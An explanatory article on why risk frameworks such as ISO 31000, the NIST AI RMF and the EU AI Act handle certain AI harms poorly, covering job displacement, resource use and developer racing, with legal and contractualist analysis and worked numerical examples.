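# Why risk management frameworks struggle with AI harms that are certain rather than probable

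## What do risk frameworks measure, and what is a certain harm?

Risk management means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be, and then deciding what to do about it. Banks, hospitals, railways and chemical plants all use some version of it, and governments and companies have adopted it for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, the main American guidance on AI and the safety policies of the large AI developers are all based on risk.

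Some effects of AI occur even when nothing goes wrong. A company that builds a data centre knows that the building will use electricity. The same is arguably true of the jobs that AI takes over and the pressure each new model puts on competing developers. The people who build AI often expect these effects and go ahead because they also expect larger benefits. Harms of this kind fit awkwardly into risk management, starting with its definitions.

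### Three definitions of risk

The most general definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its standard 31000, *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an effect as a deviation from the expected, for better or worse. The objectives are those of the organisation that manages the risk, so a polluted river is a risk to a factory only if its owner wants clean water or fears a fine. On a strict reading, an effect that everyone fully foresaw is not a deviation from the expected.

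That reading may be too strict. ISO also notes that a consequence "can be certain or uncertain". Another ISO note, in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, describes uncertainty as even a partial lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. The owner of a data centre may be sure that it will use water but unsure how much, and that uncertainty is enough to bring the water use back under the definition of risk.

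The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which is guidance, not law. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The harm need not affect the organisation's own objectives, and can fall on individuals, communities, society, the environment and the planet, among others. NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to climate change, among other things.

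Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has the shortest definition of risk, which is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The article defines 68 terms but does not define "harm". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition of risk and defines harm broadly, as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. For harmful effects, then, the American and European definitions are much the same, since both measure a possible harm by its probability combined with its severity.

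European lawmakers tied duties to this measure through risk tiers, which determine the rules that apply to a system. Teichmann identifies four tiers in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, tightly regulates high-risk uses, requires transparency for limited-risk uses and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

### From identification to acceptance

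Suppose a hospital uses ISO's process to assess software that would rank emergency patients by urgency. Its managers first set a criterion that the software may wrongly rank a heart attack as minor in no more than one patient out of 10,000. Staff then *identify* what could go wrong, including a missed heart attack. They *analyse* that risk, and tests suggest five misses in 10,000 patients, any of which could be fatal. They *evaluate* the risk by comparing this estimate with the criterion, which the software fails to meet. They then *treat* the risk by having a nurse recheck every patient the software ranks low, which reduces misses to one in 20,000 patients. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The hospital's board can formally *accept* it or send the project back. Monitoring continues after that, and a month with too many misses can restart the process.

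NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) arranges similar work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not set the criterion for acceptable risk. Each organisation has to decide, within the law, its own risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. Gipiškis and colleagues say that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it needs moral as well as technical judgment. They argue that, under the AI Act, neither safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral judgment alone, because it calls for some inquiry into what society finds acceptable.

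### Certain harms, accepted costs and externalities

A *certain harm* is one that will occur, beyond serious doubt, if an activity goes ahead, though its size may be uncertain. When a developer knows of such a harm and proceeds, usually because it expects larger benefits, the harm is an *accepted cost*. Accepting a risk is different because the harm might not occur. Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 glossary*, which explains the terms of a widely used project management method, defines accepting a risk as taking it knowing what will follow *if* it materialises.

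An *externality* is a gain or loss that an activity causes for people who are not party to it and that its price does not include. Externalities and certain harms overlap, but they are not the same. The developer's own electricity bill is certain, but it isn't an externality because the developer pays it. An explosion at a chemical plant that damages nearby houses is an externality, but it isn't certain, since a good plant may run for fifty years without one.

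Three harms from AI are candidates for the label "certain".

- **Faster AI development by rivals.** A laboratory releases a model with a new skill. Its competitors now know that the skill is attainable, they can study the model's answers, and their customers start asking for the same thing. They speed up, which leaves everyone less time to make the next models safe.
- **Labour displacement**, the loss of jobs, hours or pay when AI does work that people did. A publisher that used to send its manuals to twelve freelance translators sends them to a model and keeps two of the twelve to check the output.
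- **The use of electricity, water and land.** A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. The owner can work out that figure before construction begins.

The electricity use is more certain than the first harm, because it can be calculated almost entirely by arithmetic, while the first harm depends on a guess about what the rivals would otherwise have done.

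NIST's framework does cover harm that is already happening. Where "severe harms are actually occurring", it advises developers to stop in a safe manner until they can manage the risks. But it lists the energy demands of computing elsewhere, alongside privacy and security, among the risks that AI shares with other software.

### Issues and dis-benefits

Project managers have long kept risks and issues in separate lists. They usually define a risk as something that may happen and an issue as an unplanned event that has happened and needs someone to act on it, but the boundary varies. The University of Exeter's *Risks Versus issues* also counts an event that "will definitely occur" as an issue, because nobody can prevent it any more, and the University of Essex draws the line at "near 100% probability". The closest match to a certain harm comes from a 2008 text on space systems, quoted in *Issue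 (glossary)* from SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers. It defines an issue as having a probability equal to one, a consequence greater than zero and a date in the future. Newer definitions can be looser. According to OnlinePMCourses (2024), the seventh edition of PRINCE2 requires only that the event be relevant to the project and need the managers' consideration.

An accepted harm is better called a "dis-benefit" than an "issue", because an issue is usually defined as something outside the plan, and a dis-benefit is part of it. *PRINCE2 2009* describes a dis-benefit as an outcome that one or more stakeholders perceive as negative. Dis-benefits are actual consequences of an activity, whereas a risk may or may not materialise. In the example given, an organisation moves two of its parts onto one site. People work together better (a benefit), the site needs an extension (a cost), and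 productivity drops during the move (a dis-benefit). The investment appraisal has to put a value on all three, so the dis-benefit is weighed in deciding whether to do the project at all, rather than listed in a register of things to guard against along the way. A note under the example says that good planning should prevent any dip after the merger. This caution is useful because managers can call a loss inevitable when it only follows from how they chose to proceed.

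The disbenefit category can also exclude harms to people outside the project. The British government's 2021 standard for project delivery, which Designing Buildings' *Dis-benefit* quotes, adds the condition that the outcome must wholly or partly defeat one of the project's objectives. Under that wording, if a data centre dries up a neighbour's well, the loss is a disbenefit only if protecting the neighbour's water was one of the project's objectives.

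### Winner's tar-baby

The complaint that "risk" is the wrong word for some harms is older than AI governance. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). In the folk tale, a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets more stuck with every blow. Winner thought that environmentalists and consumer advocates began to trap themselves in the same way when they agreed to debate risk.

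Winner's argument begins with the word "hazard". If there is a deep pit beside a path that children take to school, people can see the danger without much study and agree that someone should fill or fence it. Winner argued that when the same kind of thing is called a risk, people are no longer sure of the danger or the remedy. Somebody has to establish how large the chance of harm is, and the standards of scientific proof become, in effect, moral standards for assigning blame. Prudence comes to mean waiting for better research. Somebody also has to weigh the cost of a remedy against its benefit, and psychologists point out that the people who worry about a power station also drive cars. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the harmful activity continues in the meantime. Winner called the result conservative, meaning that it favours the status quo.

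This argument rests on a claim about ordinary language, that people willingly take risks in business, sport and gambling in the hope of gain, but try to get rid of hazards. Anyone who calls pollution a risk therefore concedes from the start that it must be weighed against some benefit, and that the people who breathe it share in that benefit. Winner objected most strongly when people discussed harms that had already happened, such as cancers, birth defects and damaged land, as though their reality were "merely probabilistic". *RIsk rhetoric, neoliberal ideology, Langdon Winner* (2011), a blog post, quotes another passage from the book, on computers, in which people "must be convinced" that burdens such as unemployment and deskilling are "worth bearing". Such a burden is close to an accepted cost, except that the people who bear it must be the ones who accept it.

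Winner did not reject risk assessment altogether. He thought "risk" was an accurate word for possible mishaps with recombinant DNA, where nobody knew much about the effects, and he denied that selfish interests had corrupted the whole field.

Some of Winner's examples support his argument better than others. The pit is an easy case because nobody gains from it and a fence is cheap. Data centres and translation software have users who would miss them, so a change of vocabulary would not produce agreement on the remedy. He also cites a study of chromosome damage among residents of Love Canal, a chemical waste site in New York, whose author urged caution because there was no control group. Winner took this as an illustration of how risk assessors think, but without a control group it was hard to tell how much of the damage the chemicals had caused. His argument is strongest where cause and effect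 are not in dispute, so the certainty of each harm needs to be settled first.

### Critch and Russell's "willful indifference"

More recently, in AI research, Critch and Russell (2023) classified the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable and what they intended. Their paper, *TASRA*, borrows its method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers split a failure into branches that together cover every case. Critch and Russell start by assuming that AI has caused harm on this scale, then use up to five questions to classify it.

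| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
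| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

Type 4 covers harms that creators foresee as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence and allow to happen. Critch and Russell's examples include pollution and resource depletion. They also describe a fictional company whose automated testing reveals that it can gain users by getting people to create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit is inconclusive because nobody can interpret the testing system. Critch and Russell propose mainly social remedies, namely industry norms and continual examination of what companies do to their users, much as with food and drugs.

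Type 4 is an imperfect fit for harms that are certain. The third question is about a substantial *risk*, so Type 4 includes uncertain harms as well as certain ones. Its name also assumes a moral judgment. A developer that foresees job losses, regrets them and pays compensation has accepted a harm, but "indifferent" is a poor description of it. Type 4 also leaves out some of the harm. When ten companies each hurry because the other nine do, no single group is accountable for the pace, so the case is classified as Type 1 at the first question.

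### A probability of one

Against all this stands a simple objection. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems while they operate, define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω stands for each possible outcome, L(ω) for the size of the harm in that outcome and p(ω) for its probability; the sum runs over all outcomes. If an accident would do $100 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening, and nothing else can go wrong, then R is 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million. If an activity is certain to do $1 million of damage, R is 1 × $1 million, the same figure. The formula works for any probability up to and including 1.

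The difficulty with certain harms lies less in multiplying probability by severity than in the steps before and after. The multiplication should be easiest for a certain harm, because its probability is one and only its severity is left to estimate. An assessor who can put a number on a one-in-a-million catastrophe should have no difficulty doing the same for a data centre's water supply.

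## How certain are these harms, and certain for whom?

Strictly speaking, no harm is certain before it happens. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), a paper on the ethics of risk, quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried on a person who aims a gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger. Death or serious injury is overwhelmingly likely, but the gun might misfire or be empty. A data centre's electricity use is uncertain in the same trivial way, since the owner could go bankrupt before switching anything on. Even when "certain" means only "beyond serious doubt", people use it to answer four different questions.

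### Four questions

A decision can be certain to cause harm even when the size of the harm, the people affected and the net effect are uncertain. When the publisher decides to keep two of its twelve freelance translators, ten people will lose work. Their losses could range from a month's fees to the end of a career, depending on how soon they find other clients. Nobody knows which ten will lose work until the publisher picks the two who stay. The publisher also can't be sure whether the change does more harm than good, because the translators lose income but the publisher saves money and may start issuing manuals in languages it could never afford before.

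| Harm | Does it occur? | How large is it? | Whom does it strike? | Is the net effect bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of electricity, water and land | Yes, now | Meters can measure it | Mostly people near the site or on the same grid | Depends on local supply and on the value of the computing |
| Labour displacement | Likely | Unsure | Some occupations more than others | Depends on new jobs, prices and who gets the gains |
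| Faster AI development by rivals | Depends on what rivals would have done anyway | Hard to estimate | Potentially everyone | Disputed |

Whether a harm is certain depends only on the column on occurrence. A critic who calls job losses certain and a defender who calls them uncertain may both be right, if the critic means that some people will lose work and the defender means that nobody knows whether society will be worse off. They would disagree only if the defender doubted that anyone would lose work.

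The fourth question matters most in the case of faster AI development. Some people see the extra speed as a benefit because they think earlier AI means earlier medicines. Others think it leaves too little time for safety work. Both groups can agree that a new model made rival developers speed up.

### One hundred thousand workers

Suppose that 100,000 workers each have a 2% chance of losing a job to AI next year, and that what happens to one worker has no bearing on the others. The average number of losses is 100,000 × 0.02, or 2,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically strays from the average, is

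σ = √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44

If each of 100,000 workers independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing their job, the number of losses will almost always fall between about 1,900 and 2,100. The chance that nobody loses a job is 0.98 to the power of 100,000, a decimal with more than 870 zeros before its first nonzero digit. For a government looking at the whole group, the harm is practically certain and its size is known to within a few per cent, even though each worker is unlikely to be affected. It is therefore reasonable for each worker to plan on keeping their job and for the government to plan for about 2,000 losses.

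The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here. A new model reaches thousands of employers in the same week, and if it turns out to be good at bookkeeping, bookkeepers everywhere are in trouble together. Suppose instead that the chance for every worker is either 1% or 3%, with equal odds, depending on how good the next model is. The average is still 2,000. But the variance (the square of the standard deviation) now has two parts. One is the ordinary scatter within each case, which averages 1,950. The other is the gap between the cases, which lie 1,000 above and 1,000 below the average:

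σ = √(1,950 + 1,000²) ≈ 1,001

The actual number will be close to either 1,000 or 3,000, and almost never close to 2,000. A ministry that pays for 2,000 retraining places will have about a thousand too many or too few.

A bigger group doesn't make the total more predictable either when the workers share a shock. With ten million workers and independent chances, the average is 200,000 and the standard deviation is about 443, or a fifth of one per cent of the average. With the shared shock, the standard deviation is about 100,000, or half the average. Insurers can cope with house fires because most fires are independent, but they struggle with floods because one flood damages many houses at once. A ministry would struggle here for the same reason.

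A still larger shock can make it uncertain whether anyone is harmed. Suppose the next model either works, and each worker has a 4% chance of losing their job, or fails completely, and nobody loses a job.

| Each worker's chance of losing a job | Average losses | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody loses a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, independently | 2,000 | 44 | Practically zero |
| 1% or 3%, with equal odds | 2,000 | 1,001 | Practically zero |
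| 0% or 4%, with equal odds | 2,000 | 2,000 | One half |

If every lost job does the same damage, Banerjee and Raju's expected-harm formula gives all three cases the same score, even though job losses are certain in two of them and have an even chance of happening in the other. A regulator therefore can't tell from expected harm alone whether to prepare for a certain loss or guard against a possible one, and also needs to know the spread of possible outcomes.

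### Knowledge and recklessness

Lawyers have long had to decide how much it matters that someone foresaw a harm. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four grades of blame. A man who burns down his own building for the insurance money while a tenant is asleep upstairs kills *purposely* if he intends the tenant's death. He kills *knowingly* if he doesn't want the tenant dead but is aware that death is "practically certain". He kills *recklessly* if he knows that the tenant is sometimes at home and consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He kills *negligently* if he never thinks of a tenant but should have. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. States have put these grades into their own statutes, and Justia's *2022 New Jersey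 Revised Statutes* (2022) has the same "practically certain" test for results.

The boundary between recklessness and knowledge is close to the boundary between a risk and a certain harm, and the two definitions treat the reasons for accepting a harm differently. A reckless person disregards an *unjustifiable* risk, so a builder who takes a small risk for a good reason isn't reckless. The definition of knowledge has no such condition, so someone who is practically certain that a death will follow acts knowingly however good their reasons, and has to offer those reasons separately, as a justification. The expected-harm formula doesn't change in this way when a harm goes from probable to certain.

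The Code's test also depends on what the person is aware of, not on the true odds. A developer who never estimates how many jobs a product will replace is harder to accuse of knowledge than one who commissions a careful forecast. The Code partly closes this gap for existing facts, where awareness of a "high probability" is enough unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. For future results, it still requires practical certainty.

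Tort law, under which people sue one another for compensation, goes further and counts some knowledge as intent. In a famous Washington State case, included in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*, a five-year-old boy named Brian moved a garden chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. The court relied on the first Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. Under that rule, it was enough if Brian knew that her contact with the ground was "substantially certain", even if he did not want her to fall. The Institute kept the rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which says that a person intends a harm if they act in order to cause it or know that it is substantially certain to result from their act.

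### When a firm knows only that someone will get hurt

Read literally, the substantial-certainty test would treat many ordinary businesses as intentional wrongdoers. In examples from the Restatement's commentary, a landowner who commissions a tall building can predict that some workers will be seriously injured, a railway company can be sure of accidents over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will cut themselves. The commentary denies that any of them intends the injuries. It suggests limiting the test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area".

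One reason for the limit is that certainty depends on how much activity one adds together. If each trip by a delivery van has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian, a company that makes ten million trips a year should expect ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If the same business were split among a hundred companies with 100,000 trips each, each company's chance of injuring anyone would be just under 10%. Without the limit, the large company would count as injuring people intentionally and the small ones would not, even though the expected total number of injuries is the same.

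Even with this limit, an injured pedestrian can sue for negligence. A court will then ask whether the company took reasonable care, and it can consider the benefits of delivery and the cost of further precautions. If statistical certainty counted as intent, courts would have much less room to weigh these factors, and it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully build a bridge or run a railway.

In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguished *individualized knowledge*, that an act will harm a particular person, from *statistical knowledge*, that a large activity or a long series of acts will harm somebody. The law usually presumes that a person with individualized knowledge is highly culpable, while a firm with statistical knowledge may not even be negligent. Simons gave the distinction a qualified defence. He argued that concentrating a very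 high risk on one person needs a much stronger justification than spreading small risks over many people, even if the number of injuries is the same. He also argued that if each small risk was justified when the firm took it, adding the risks together does not by itself make the firm culpable. The distinction depends little on whether the victims' identities are known. Someone who throws a bomb into a full railway carriage may not know any of the passengers, but still puts each of them in grave danger.

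On this view, two firms can know the same harm in different ways. The publisher knows that ten of twelve particular translators will lose their contracts. The company that made the translation model knows only that translators somewhere will lose work. Similarly, the owner of a data centre may know that its wells will lower the water under four neighbouring farms, while the air pollution from the power stations that supply it spreads thinly over a whole region. (Losing a contract is not physical harm, and a business may generally stop buying a service, so the translators would have no claim in battery. The comparison concerns foresight.)

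Simons's distinction between individualized and statistical knowledge of harm explains why a railway company that expects some deaths is not a murderer. It works less well as a guide to AI policy, because the developer whose product displaces the most people usually knows the least about them as individuals. A small firm that dismisses six clerks knows who they are, while a developer that sold software to fifty thousand such firms knows only statistically that clerks will lose their jobs. If the legal distinction settled how much each should care about the harm, the developer would be expected to care less because it sold to so many firms.

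### Statistical and identified victims

People also respond differently to identified victims and statistical ones. In a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He expected strangers to send a flood of small donations for her. But he thought few people would donate if they heard that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and a few more patients would die.

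Schelling thought economists could still put a value on preventing such anonymous deaths by finding out what people would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Regulators use such figures to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it should prevent.

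Environmental law scholar Lisa Heinzerling attacked the practice in "The Rights of Statistical People" (2000), arguing that analysts had in effect invented a class of people with fewer rights than everyone else. No government would let a factory kill a named person because the factory was worth more than $10 million. Yet when an agency permits a pollutant that it expects to kill ten people, ten real people die, and they differ from the named person only in that nobody knew their names in advance. A person who accepts $100 for a tiny risk also hasn't agreed to die for $10 million.

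Heinzerling was right that a statistical death is a death, but that doesn't mean a government must treat every expected death as it would treat the killing of a named person. Any speed limit above walking pace will lead to some deaths, and most people who know this still want to drive. An agency that uses the value of a statistical life at least has to count the deaths it expects. Heinzerling's argument is more useful on the question of who bears a risk and who gains from it. Drivers benefit from the roads that endanger them, but a factory's neighbours may not benefit from the smoke they breathe.

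Some victims can never be identified. If an insurer dismisses thirty claims handlers, they know who they are and can appear on the local news. If it instead uses software for the extra work and hires thirty fewer school leavers over the next three years, thirty people miss out on a job, but no one will ever know who they are.

### Judging a policy by each person's prospects

Johann Frick argues in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) that the difference between statistical and identified victims is morally important. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. On this view, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Contractualists would save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. The view is harder to apply when nobody yet knows who will suffer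 the loss.

Rüger explains Frick's answer through the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

- The *laming vaccine* saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The *lottery vaccine* gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- The *selective vaccine* keeps 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 particular children, whose genes make it useless and whose names the doctors know.

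The lottery vaccine and the selective vaccine both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick prefers the lottery vaccine to the laming one, and the laming vaccine to the selective one. With the lottery vaccine, he writes, "we know that someone will die", whereas with the selective vaccine "there is someone whom we know will die".

His main argument starts with a single child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The laming vaccine gives her 8 for certain, while the lottery vaccine gives her 9.99 on average (0.999 × 10). Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the lottery vaccine, and the same is true for each of the other children. If Ann dies, the doctors can still tell her parents that they did what was best for her given what they knew. They could not say this to the parents of a child whom the selective vaccine was bound to fail.

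The obvious objection is that at least one child is almost certain to die with the lottery vaccine, since the chance that it saves all million children is less than one in 10 to the power of 434. That child could have lived with a paralysed leg, and so has a far stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would have had. A contractualist who compares people's complaints after the fact will therefore choose the laming vaccine. Scanlon originally reasoned this way, but later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's paper.

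Rüger finds the single-child argument "very seductive" but thinks that contractualists should reject it. Suppose that the doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the selective vaccine is useless, but then lose the names in a computer failure. Each child's prospects are now the same as under the lottery vaccine, so Frick's reasoning permits the selective vaccine, even though the same 1,000 children are still doomed and only the doctors' records have changed.

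Rüger makes the same point with another case, in which 26 hostages are held in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes with heavy glass, disfiguring the hostages inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist saves her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, we should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

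Frick considered a case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thought doctors could justify going ahead without it, since there are reasonable limits to what they must spend on finding out. That argument does little to excuse anyone who could find out cheaply. A company that plans to cut 30 of its 300 posts can't improve its moral position by asking the personnel department to withhold the names until the board has voted.

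In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that contractualists owe justifications to actual people, so they should give priority to standpoints they know belong to somebody over standpoints that may belong to nobody. Two policies with the same expected loss can then call for different verdicts. Among the 100,000 workers, this priority would separate the case of independent 2% chances, where some people will certainly lose their jobs, from the case where the model may fail and nobody loses anything. It would also give a reason, missing from the expected-harm formula, to treat harms that are certain as a separate category, even when the victims are anonymous.

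Frick's argument also requires the policy to improve each person's prospects separately. Suppose that losing a job is a loss worth $50,000 to a worker, and that AI saves everyone $1,500 a year on shopping. A 2% chance of losing the job costs $1,000 on average, so each worker comes out $500 ahead and the argument works. If the $1,500 goes to shareholders elsewhere instead, each worker is $1,000 behind and the argument fails, even though the total gain to society is the same. It also fails if the 2% is only an average across workers with different risks. Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 workers are translators with a 50% chance of losing their jobs, and the rest face no risk. The translators are then $23,500 behind on average, so the policy can't be justified to them as being in their interest.

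Even where the argument succeeds, it gives little basis for compensating the losers afterwards. In the favourable version, 98,000 people end up $1,500 better off and 2,000 end up $48,500 worse off. Most people would say the winners owe the losers something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a view based on prospects beforehand cannot explain why. On that view, the 2,000 were due no justification beyond having had the same good prospects as everyone else.

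## What happens to a certain harm inside a risk assessment?

A calculation of expected harm has to include any loss that is certain to happen. In practice, assessors often exclude such a loss before they start calculating, or understate it.

Suppose that a company is about to release a general-purpose model that is unusually good at answering customers' complaints, and its assessors are considering two harms. The first is certain. 10,000 people who now do this work will lose their jobs, at an average cost of $50,000 each before they find other work, or $500 million in total. The second is a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals will use the model in a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, which gives an expected cost of $100 million. The expected harm from the job losses is therefore five times that from the attack.

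### Harms that are not events

Before assessors can measure a risk, they have to decide what counts as one, and many look for events. The British government's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies the country should prepare for. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials use it to rate "acute" risks, which are separate events with a beginning and an end, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. They use another method for "chronic" risks, which erode the economy or people's way of life over many years. The guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk.

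A very large harm can leave the register this way. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials said they had removed serious and organised crime from that year's register because they now classed it as chronic. They put its cost to the country at £37 billion a year or more. Two years later, the UK government published its first separate assessment of such harms, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them.

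Assessing events separately from ongoing harms is sensible as long as somebody assesses both. Emergency planners can't do much about a slow loss of jobs, and Britain's National Crime Agency already publishes its own yearly report on organised crime. But a company that assesses only events, and keeps no separate list of ongoing harms, will have no record of the 10,000 jobs.

Assessors can also exclude a harm because the chain of causes is too long. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss how to limit the likelihood and severity of harm that an AI company may accept. They start from the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. Because so many harms would pass that test, they suggest a threshold might cover only first-order effects. In their example, it would cover attacks by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced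 by AI.

Directness alone doesn't explain where that line falls, because someone has to decide to launch the cyberattack, just as an employer has to decide to dismiss the complaints staff. Koessler and her co-authors give a better reason elsewhere in the paper. They argue that thresholds make most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, when no other developer further down the chain can be held responsible. They are writing about public safety and security, and they concede that the line between first-order and later effects can be blurry.

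The amount of harm an assessor finds also depends on the period the assessment covers. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year. If employers dismiss the 10,000 people evenly over four years, an assessor with a twelve-month window will find $125 million of harm instead of $500 million. Koessler and her co-authors do point out that a shorter window calls for a stricter limit.

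### The severity gate

Job losses that stay in scope may still be too small to count. Some companies set a severity gate, a minimum size a harm has to reach before the company's safety rules apply to it. OpenAI's gate is hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Suppose the company in the example has a slightly lower gate of $100 billion. The attack is just large enough to pass it. The job losses amount to half of one per cent of the gate, so the assessors set them aside even though they are certain.

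There are good reasons to have a gate. A safety team has limited time, and a country that can absorb many losses of $500 million might not recover from one of $100 billion, so it is reasonable to give extra weight to each dollar lost in a catastrophe. To rank the attack above the job losses, an assessor has to treat a dollar of catastrophic damage as more than five times as bad as a dollar of lost pay. Some people would accept that ratio, but a gate goes much further because it gives the lost pay a weight of zero.

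The gate also misses harms that are large only in total. Suppose that, over a few years, AI companies release 400 products that each cost workers $500 million. Together they do $200 billion of damage, twice the gate's threshold, but no single product reaches it. If the products come from many different companies, it may be nobody's job to add up the damage.

Other industries know how to deal with this problem. Koessler and her co-authors describe how American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. When the regulators switched to one limit for all three dangers together, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. The principle is that the limit on each part should shrink as the number of parts grows. An AI regulator who expected 400 similar releases and worried about total harm of $100 billion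 would set the threshold for each release at $250 million, which the job losses would easily exceed.

### Two harms in a five-by-five matrix

Many organisations rate risks on a grid called a risk matrix instead of estimating them in money. Assessors give each risk a rating from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and often multiply the two. The British register has a five-by-five matrix, but officials plot risks on it without multiplying the ratings. Its lowest likelihood rating covers anything under 0.2%, and its highest covers anything over 25%.

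Suppose the company uses these likelihood ratings and sets its own impact ratings. A loss under $1 billion gets a 1, and the higher ratings start at $1 billion, $5 billion, $25 billion and $100 billion. The table adds two other harms for comparison.

| Harm | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | 1 × 5 | 5 |
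| Job losses | Certain | $500 million | $500 million | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Product recall | 26% | $500 million | $130 million | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Long service outage | 30% | $1.5 billion | $450 million | 5 × 2 | 10 |

The job losses get the same score as an attack whose expected cost is a fifth as large. They also get the same score as a recall that probably won't happen, because the top likelihood rating covers everything from 26% to certainty. The outage scores twice as high as the job losses, although its expected cost is lower. The Cabinet Office starts its top band this low because every risk in the British assessment is fairly unlikely. That reason doesn't apply when a company uses the scale for a harm that is sure to happen.

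The matrix in Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating* gives a different answer. Its top likelihood rating is for chances above 99%, and its top impact rating is for losses above $3.5 million. The job losses score 25 and the attack scores 5, which happens to be the right ratio. But a certain loss of $4 million would also score 25. A college doesn't need to distinguish that loss from the job losses, since it might never recover from either, but the matrix is useless for comparing harms to a whole country.

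Analysts have long known about these problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of such grids and found four faults.

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks end up with the same rating, as the recall and the job losses do.
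- **Wrong rankings.** A smaller risk can get the higher rating, like the outage in the table.
- **Poor use of money.** Ratings are not enough to decide what to spend on each risk. If $20 million would buy either retraining that saves workers $150 million or security work that lowers the expected cost of the attack by $50 million, two scores of 5 are no help in choosing.
- **Ambiguous ratings.** When the consequences are uncertain, people have to use their own judgment to rate the severity. An attack might do $1 billion of damage or $300 billion, and one assessor may rate the average while another rates the worst case.

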